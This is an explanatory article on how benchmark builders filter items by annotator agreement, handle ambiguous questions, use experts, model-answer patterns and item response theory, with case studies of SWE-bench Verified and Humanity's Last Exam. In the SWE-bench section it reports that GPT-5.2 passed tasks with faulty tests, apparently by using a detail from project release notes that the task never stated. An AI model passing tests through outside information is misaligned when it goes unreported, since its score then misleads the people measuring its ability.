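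Filtering also treats majority and minority readings differently. Suppose 10% of workers consistently share a different reading of a certain kind of item, and the builders require five unanimous votes. About 41% of these items will be removed because the five workers disagree. About 59% will be kept with the majority's reading as the gold label, and only one in 100,000 will be kept with the minority's. A model that shares the minority's reading will therefore be marked wrong on nearly all the items that remain.

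The two sides are closer than they may appear. Plank accepts that a single answer makes sense where people largely agree, such as on whether a picture shows a bird. Plank also says researchers have largely overlooked the problem of telling errors from real variation. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often people disagree for reasons other than carelessness.

### Does disagreement last when more people vote?

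Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on natural language inference in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair. Workers used a slider running from definitely false to definitely true to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. The researchers discarded the ratings of 14 workers who agreed unusually poorly with the others and of 37 who had given too few usable ratings. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, because some people use the ends of a slider more than others. The final set had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

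If a pair has one true answer and workers miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve, but if workers divide into camps, there should be two or more peaks. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest: a single bell curve, and a mixture of as many curves as seemed necessary to fit the ratings. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings, since peaks that had appeared by chance would not help to predict new ones.

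One curve was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs. Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always did better, so its extra peaks reflected a pattern that new raters repeated. The disagreements also persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski varied how much context the raters saw. Bowman and Dahl's figure of 20% ambiguous examples comes from this study, and Plank treats it as a minimum.

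Discarding the workers who agreed least with others should have made separate peaks harder to find, which strengthens the result. But ratings cluster at the ends of a slider, and two bell curves can fit a lopsided distribution better than one, so some of the extra peaks may not reflect separate readings.

A stable split also doesn't prove that both answers are defensible, because many people may find the same item difficult. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes this problem with complement coercion, which occurs in sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a missing activity such as reading. Workers disagreed about inferences from these sentences because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario, although typically only one label was correct. Recording all the votes on these items would preserve a common mistake.

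A more direct test is to remove the suspected ambiguity and see whether the disagreement goes away. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, did this with inference items that linguists had marked as ambiguous. In one, it is March and a couple plan to schedule their wedding for "next December". Asked whether that meant next year, three of nine workers said yes, four said no and two chose neutral. All nine said yes when the researchers changed the phrase to "December next year", and all nine said no when it was "the coming December". Across the collection, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.67.

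The researchers also showed the workers possible rewordings of each ambiguous sentence and asked whether the sentence could mean each one. Workers accepted 96.7% of the true readings. They were probably too generous, since they also accepted 46.7% of the machine-made paraphrases included as decoys. Even so, most workers could see both readings and had to pick one because the form allowed only one answer, so a five-to-four vote on such an item need not come from two groups with different views.

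An agreement filter would have missed some of these items. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news, but seven of the nine workers gave the same label to the item that contained it. At that rate, three workers would all agree about half the time.

### Open and closed questions

The right amount of agreement to ask for also depends on the kind of question. A closed question has a fixed list of answers, while an open one lets workers write or highlight whatever they think fits. Dumitrache and colleagues compared two tasks of each kind using CrowdTruth, a method that accepts any answer with a high enough score. The score of an answer *a* is

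*n*ₐ / √(sum of the squared counts of all answers),

where *n*ₐ is the number of workers who gave it. In one example, ten workers describe a sound with keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". The square root is about 6.3, so "animal" scores 0.79 and "echo" 0.16. A majority vote would accept only "animal", although all five keywords could describe the same recording.

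The researchers tried a range of thresholds and compared the answers accepted at each one with trusted answers. The best threshold was 0.6 when workers picked medical relations from a list and 0.4 when they picked the news events that a tweet mentioned. It was only 0.1 when they described sounds and 0.05 when they highlighted the words in a news sentence that refer to events.

Part of this difference comes from the formula. If every worker highlights the same ten words in a sentence, each word scores only 0.32, so open tasks need lower thresholds. But Dumitrache and colleagues also tested a plain majority vote, which does not have this problem. On the news sentences, it found 38% of the correct words, compared with 93% for CrowdTruth at its best threshold. Over 98% of the words each method accepted were correct, so the stricter majority vote gained almost no accuracy by rejecting more than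 half of the correct words.

These thresholds decide which answers to accept for an item, whereas an agreement filter decides whether to keep the item. The researchers also chose the best thresholds on the same data they used to measure the results, and four tasks are a small sample. But the general lesson probably applies to agreement filters too. Workers can give different answers to an open question without any of them being wrong, so requiring unanimity there would remove a lot of good material. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for difficult tasks and lowering it for subjective ones, though they admit that difficulty and subjectivity are hard to measure.

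### Rewriting the item and voting again

If an item's wording causes the disagreement, test builders can change it. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *BBQ*, which tests whether models rely on stereotypes when they answer questions. Each of its 325 templates has a short text that leaves the answer open, a longer one that settles it, and two opposite questions about each text. The right answer for the short text is always "can't tell".

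The researchers took one item of each of the four types from every template and gave each item to five workers. An item passed if at least four of them chose the gold label. If any of the four items failed, the researchers edited the template and had workers label all four again, until all passed.

Among the short texts, most of the templates that needed editing were about age and physical appearance. In one, an overweight person and a thin person talk at dinner about their New Year's diets, and the question is who fails at dieting. Many workers chose the overweight person, although the answer isn't in the text. The researchers added to the text that both people had only recently started their diets, and the template then passed. For some age templates, they suspect that workers chose the statistically likely answer, since older people do lose their hearing more often.

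Dropping these templates would have weakened the test on questions where people themselves jump to the stereotypical answer. It would also have removed many items, because a template produces 180 questions on average and most categories have only 25 templates. Voting again was cheap. Workers earned 10 cents per answer, so 20 votes on a template cost $2 before fees and control questions. The greater burden was probably on the researchers' own time. For example, a template about the stereotype that Jews have divided loyalties needed several rounds of edits. The stereotype concerns loyalty to Israel, but the researchers could not mention Israel because the same text had to make sense for other religions.

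Repeated voting also gives an unclear item several chances to pass by luck. Suppose 60% of workers choose the gold label and the edits make no difference. The item then has a 34% chance of getting the required four of five votes in one round, and a 71% chance of doing so at least once in three rounds. Builders can check for this by collecting new votes on the finished test. When Parrish and colleagues did this for 300 items, individual workers matched the gold label 95.7% of the time and the majority matched it 99.7% of the time, so luck cannot have let many bad items through.

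An edited item may measure something slightly different from the original. Saying that someone has just started a diet leaves the reader less to guess, which may make the item easier for models too. Builders also cannot reword a photograph, and an edited customer review is no longer a real one. The laboratory stories that Yu and colleagues invented would have been good candidates for editing, since a few changes to two templates might have saved many of the 379 questions they lost.

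### Accepting more than one answer

Builders can also keep the ambiguous wording and record every defensible answer. Liu and colleagues did this in AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 inference items, 35% of which have two or three correct labels. Each of these labels comes with a rewording of the item that makes that label the only correct one. For the wedding item, both entailment and contradiction are correct.

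This takes much more skilled work than a vote. A language model wrote most of the candidates, and 37 linguistics students annotated them, with two students per item. One of the researchers then merged their annotations and could add readings that both students had missed. Of the 2,616 candidates, 1,503 (57%) remained. That is about the same as SNLI's yield under unanimity, though here many of the losses came from poorly written candidates.

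Experts can also disagree about which answers are defensible. When four of the researchers annotated the same 50 items, their chance-corrected agreement on whether a label was defensible was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and only 0.44 for neutral. The test's builders therefore still have to settle disagreements about which answers to count as correct.

They also have to choose a scoring rule. If a model gets the point for any accepted answer, a random guess is right two thirds of the time on an item with two correct labels out of three, so a correct answer is weak evidence of the model's ability. One of AmbiEnt's measures therefore requires the exact set of labels. There are seven possible sets, so a random guess is right one time in seven, and the best model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task in 2023 got 43.6% right. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks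 could not expose this weakness because their builders had systematically removed ambiguous items.

### Scoring a model against the spread of answers

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to predict how human answers are distributed, so that a model gets credit for recognising that 60% of people would say yes and 40% no. Plank lists several measures for this. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

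*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who give answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives it. The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the two distributions move apart. If people split 60–40, a model that splits 50–50 scores 0.02, and one that splits 90–10 in favour of the popular answer scores 0.31. Ordinary accuracy would prefer the second model.

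The main cost is paying for more votes. If an item divides people 60–40, the share observed from five votes has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. With 100 votes, as in ChaosNLI, the standard error is about 5 points. At OCNLI's price of 2.8 cents per label, collecting 100 votes on each of 1,000 items would cost $2,800, compared with $140 for five votes each.

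Careless votes also become part of the target. Suppose an item is clear but 8% of workers answer it wrong by mistake. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% then scores 0.10, much worse than the 0.002 for a model that gives it 90%. A model that is certain of the right answer gets an infinite penalty. Some researchers use the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit, but it still rewards a model for imitating people's mistakes. The approach therefore suits matters of opinion better than questions with a correct answer that some people miss.

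### Reporting results by level of agreement

The easiest alternative is to keep the contested items but publish separate scores for unanimous items, items with one dissenter, and so on. Builders who collect several votes per item already have the data for this, unless they stopped collecting votes on an item after the first dissent. Readers who want only clear items can use the score for unanimous items, and others can see how a model does on the rest.

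Splitting a test makes each score less precise. The New York University experiment had 142 contested questions in its baseline group. A score of 75% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 3 points for the whole group. The new votes in ChaosNLI showed that contested items also have less reliable gold labels, so a low score on them may partly reflect wrong labels.

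Three tests from 2026 (OmniVCBench, UrduMMLU and one by Yu and colleagues) kept only the items on which all annotators agreed. DelegationBench, also from 2026, kept the scenarios on which annotators split two to one and compared the models' ranking with and without them.

Builders who filter can still let others make such comparisons. Plank urges them to release each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data, along with details such as how long each answer took. Röttger and colleagues published the annotations for every case they had written, including the 173 they left out of HateCheck.

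## Does the method still work when the questions are too hard for the people checking them?

An agreement filter relies on checkers who nearly always get clear items right. On hard questions they often don't, so a dissenting vote may mean either that the question is ambiguous or that the checker couldn't solve it. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's coin-flip model groups ambiguous items together with items that are clear but too hard for the checker.

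If each checker has a 60% chance of answering a clear question correctly, three checkers will all get it right 22% of the time (0.6³). The next table shows how many clear questions are kept at other levels of difficulty.

| Chance that a checker solves the question | All three right | At least two of three right | At least one of three right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 86% | 99% | over 99% |
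| 80% | 51% | 90% | 99% |
| 60% | 22% | 65% | 94% |
| 30% | 3% | 22% | 66% |

Requiring unanimity removes the hardest clear questions first, which builders of difficult tests most want to keep. It can also raise the share of ambiguous questions. A question that divides checkers evenly between two answers has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three checkers' votes for the gold label, while a clear question that only 30% of checkers can solve has about a 3% chance. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidates are clear and 100 are evenly split. If checkers solve 95% of the clear ones, fewer than 2% of the surviving questions are ambiguous. If they solve 30%, only about 24 clear questions survive along with 12 ambiguous ones, so a third of the test is ambiguous, up from a tenth before filtering.

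### Specialists instead of crowd workers

GPQA replaced crowd workers with people who had, or were working towards, a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry. Two experts in the question's field answered each question, as did three skilled people from other fields who could search the web. The experts' accuracy was 65% and the non-experts' was 34%, where guessing would give 25%. The 34% comes from *All evaluations*, a list of tests by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. The firm lists this figure under GPQA Diamond, but it describes the whole collection.

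That collection has 546 questions, the main set has 448, and Diamond has 198. Land and Bikel describe Diamond's rule as requiring both experts to answer correctly. Most of the non-experts also had to fail, which removed questions that were too easy. If each expert had a 65% chance of answering any question correctly, both would be right on 42% of them. Diamond contains 36% of the collection.

Even these questions remained hard for experts. In 2024 OpenAI had a new group of people with PhDs answer Diamond, and they scored about 70%. At that rate, requiring a third expert to be right would have removed about 60 of the 198 questions. Most of the removed questions would have been sound, since the best models of 2026 match the gold label on all but about ten Diamond questions. Some models may have seen the answers in training, but this seems unlikely to account for most of the difference.

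The two-expert rule therefore seems to have kept out most bad questions, but it also left a test on which models could score near the maximum. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped Diamond from its index of model ability on 4 September, calling it saturated.

Builders can keep some of the hard questions by showing the author's solution to checkers who answered wrongly, since people can often follow a solution that they could not find. GPQA's experts saw the author's explanation after they answered, and some then recognised their mistakes. Suppose that checkers solve 60% of clear questions and, when they fail, accept a correct explanation 90% of the time. Each checker then approves 96% of clear questions, and all three checkers approve 88% of them, compared with 22% without the explanations.

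However, a good explanation can also persuade someone whose original answer was defensible. If checkers are evenly split between two readings of a question, and the explanation persuades 70% of those who disagree with the author, the question gets three approvals 61% of the time instead of 12.5%. Builders can reduce this problem by asking checkers whether their original answer is also defensible, as well as whether the author's solution is correct.

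### Three developers for each programming task

Checkers can also judge whether a task is fair without solving it. SWE-bench, a programming test from 2023, gives a model a reported problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code. The model changes the code, and tests it cannot see check whether the change works. A task is unfair if the tests require something the description leaves out, or if they accept only one of several good solutions.

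OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how three experienced developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks in 2024. The developers rated the severity of possible faults from 0 to 3. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so one developer could remove a task by giving it a 2 or 3. This rule and a check for other serious faults removed 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

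All three developers had to find a task acceptable, but none had to solve it, so a very hard task could still pass. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 33% on the filtered set, compared with 16% on the original. Its score also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests the filter did more than select easy tasks.

The 2026 audit found that many unfair tasks had passed. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had struggled with, this rate can't be applied to the whole set. But those 82 tasks alone are 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

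In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three because the programmer had originally fixed all three at once.

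A reviewer can easily miss such faults because the official solution passes and looks reasonable. The faults become visible when a different, equally good solution fails. The model's failed attempts gave the second group of engineers many such solutions to examine, which may have helped them more than having extra reviewers.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best model was at 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit. But some models passed faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a parameter the task didn't state, apparently from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

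Models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that test too, with an automated pipeline that reads models' attempts and records of their failures to flag tasks likely to be faulty.

### Requiring a minimum number of solvers

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in 2025, uses a much looser standard. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The builders kept a puzzle if at least two people solved it within two attempts. People solved only about 60% of the puzzles they tried, so requiring unanimity would have removed most of the puzzles.

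Requiring only two correct answers protects hard puzzles well. Suppose ten people try each puzzle. A puzzle that 60% of people can solve will almost always get at least two correct answers, and one that 30% can solve will get them 85% of the time. If all ten people had to answer correctly, the first puzzle would have a 0.6% chance of being kept and the second a chance of nearly zero.

Two correct answers are also strong evidence that the puzzle can be solved, because people are unlikely to fill in a large grid correctly by guessing. The same rule would be nearly useless for multiple-choice questions. If ten people guess among four options, at least two will pick the gold label 76% of the time, even when the question makes no sense.

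The rule doesn't test whether the intended answer is the only defensible one. If half of the solvers see one pattern and half see another, at least two of ten will choose the intended pattern 99% of the time. Even if only a fifth see the intended pattern, the puzzle will pass 62% of the time. The rule also becomes weaker as more people try each puzzle. With two people it requires unanimity, but with 50 it would pass almost any puzzle that a few people can solve. Builders who use such a rule should therefore report how many people tried each task as well as how many succeeded.

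Giving solvers two attempts reduces the harm, because someone who notices both patterns can submit both answers. But a solver who sees only the unintended pattern will still fail. Models also get two attempts on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, also requires a minimum number of people to solve each task, but the rule is safer there because a good solution doesn't have to match the builders' own. Its tasks are small games without instructions, and players have to discover the goal by acting. The game detects when a player has reached the goal, so any strategy that gets there succeeds. A game can still be confusing, however.

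### Looking for faults in the pattern of models' answers

All of these rules depend on people who can judge the question. Land and Bikel's audit instead relied on how success on an item changes with the ability of the model. Their method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together. In the version they used, the probability that a model matches the gold label is

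*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The model's ability is θ, and the other four numbers describe the item. Its difficulty, *b*, is the ability level at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and *a* is how steep the curve is there. The success rate of very weak models is *c*, which is often close to what guessing would give, and *d* is the success rate that extremely strong models would reach.

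*d* should be close to 1 for a sound item, however hard it is, and close to 0 for an item with a wrong gold label. For example, on a four-option question with *c* = 0.25, *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, a weak model (ability −1) matches the gold label 26% of the time and a strong model (ability 2) matches it 91% of the time. If *d* is 0 instead, the weak model matches it 25% of the time and the strong model only 3%.

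Land and Bikel first estimated the ability of their 114 models from 16,300 items on which better models usually did better. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0. The suspicion score measures how much better the second curve explains the answers than the first (its log-likelihood minus the first's, averaged over models). A positive score means the item looks more like one with a wrong label.

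The full method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. GPT-5.4, the judge, classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models missed them, did nearly as well. Of its top 200 items, 91.5% were mislabelled, compared with 95% for the full method.

The method needs a fairly large and varied group of models. With half the models, 97% of the 100 most suspicious items were indeed mislabelled, but with only seven models the figure fell to 71%.

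The method flagged six of the hard questions in GPQA Diamond, and Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because they assumed that GPQA's gold labels were correct. On each of these questions, weak models answered almost at random and strong ones converged on the same wrong option. GPQA's writers had designed such options to tempt people who know something about the subject but not enough. A tempting wrong option and a wrong gold label can therefore produce the same pattern of answers, and adding more models would not help to distinguish them.

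Some of the six may be faulty after all. One asks which of several pitfalls are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics, and the models' answers differ from the gold label on whether to include one more pitfall. That seems to be more a matter of judgement than of difficult calculation, but only a specialist could tell.

### Correcting Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a harder case, because its builders selected questions that models got wrong. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, place the test "at the frontier of human knowledge". According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions. A question passed only if several leading models failed to answer it or, if it was multiple-choice, did no better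 than chance. About 13,000 questions passed.

This step lets in nearly every question with a wrong gold label, because a model that gives the right answer counts as having failed. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong labels and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that got through, or 27%. People with graduate degrees in the relevant field then reviewed the questions in two rounds. But many questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. The reviewers' approval was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was correct than two experts reaching it independently would have been.

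The organisers later paid the public to report errors and removed the ones they confirmed. They also looked for questions whose answers were easy to find online. If a model answered a question correctly with a search engine but incorrectly without one, a person checked it. After these changes the test had 2,500 questions.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the accompanying solution separately, and several models tried each question eight times. Experts at Alibaba, the Chinese company that ran the project, then made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where a question seemed fixable, two independent teams proposed corrections and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The researchers published the other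 689, which remained uncertain, as a separate set.

Some of the 1,143 revisions only corrected the solution, which graders don't use, so the total overstates how many questions had faults that affect scores. The next table gives a better idea by comparing scores before and after the corrections on the questions without images. Its last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

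| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Each of these models gained roughly a quarter as much on the whole test as on the changed questions, so about a quarter of the questions must have changed in wording or answer. Some of the changes only repaired formulas or notation, but the large gains show that many affected the models' scores.

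After the corrections, all four models did better on the changed questions than on the test as a whole. One likely reason is that an easy question with a wrong gold label could pass the original difficulty check, and correcting the label made it easy again. Another is that the audit used models' answers as evidence. When several models agree on a convincing alternative, an expert has good reason to look again, but a wrong label on a question that no model can solve is much harder to notice. The corrections may also lean towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final choices.

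Zhai and colleagues found that most faults in the answers were plain errors. Among the original answers that were corrected and had a recorded fault, the share that were simply wrong ranged from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. But the line between a wrong answer and an ambiguous question was not always clear. One question concerned a method for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another determines how much of it to accept. The task was to give the share accepted when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because the two steps use different numerical routines on the hardware. The corrected answer is all of it, which is right in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer for a real system, so adding "in theory" to the question might have been a better repair than changing the answer.

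The experts also reached decisions more often in some subjects than in others. Among the questions they had not accepted unchanged, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers wrong and 60% right, but marked roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. The reasons included missing assumptions, unresolved disagreement between experts and a lack of relevant expertise. In these fields, the audit often could not show whether a question was ambiguous or just too hard for the people checking it.

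The Center for AI Safety updates a version of the test called HLE-Rolling with corrections from outside experts. The September 2026 release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones that the organisers had kept private. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions.

### What models' answers can distinguish

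Different patterns in models' answers point to different explanations:

| Pattern in the answers | Likely explanations |
| --- | --- |
| Stronger models match the gold label more often | The question is sound, though it may be hard |
| Stronger models converge on another answer | The gold label is wrong, or a wrong option is very tempting |
| Strong models divide between two answers | The question is ambiguous, or half of them make the same mistake |
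| All models fail, with many different answers | The question is too hard for them, or nobody can answer it |

The first pattern is the most useful for filtering a hard test because it can identify a valid question that most human checkers failed, which a count of their votes cannot do. Models' answers therefore separate difficulty from wrong labels better than votes do, as long as some of the models can solve the question. They are less useful for detecting ambiguity. If strong models all prefer the same reading of an ambiguous question, as Kohli's results suggest they often would, the question will look either sound or mislabelled, depending on which reading the builders recorded.

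Models' stated confidence gives some help in telling hard questions from faulty ones. A model should be unsure of its answer when it cannot solve a question, but it may be confident and still be marked wrong when the gold label is wrong. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the faulty questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error on them, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. A confident answer that disagrees with the gold label is therefore a reason to check the label, though models can also be confidently wrong about hard questions.

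When every model fails an item, the ability curve provides no evidence about it. Land and Bikel had to leave 27 such items out of their fit and inspect them by hand. In a very hard new test, most of the questions could be like this.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose contributors faced this problem. They had to write a full solution to each of their questions, and several found a mistake in their own answer while doing so. All contributors could then read one another's questions and solutions along with the models' answers, which exposed more errors. Questions that no model had solved went back to their authors for another review. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but an author who missed a second interpretation of a question the first time may well miss it again, so sending those questions to another specialist as well would be safer.
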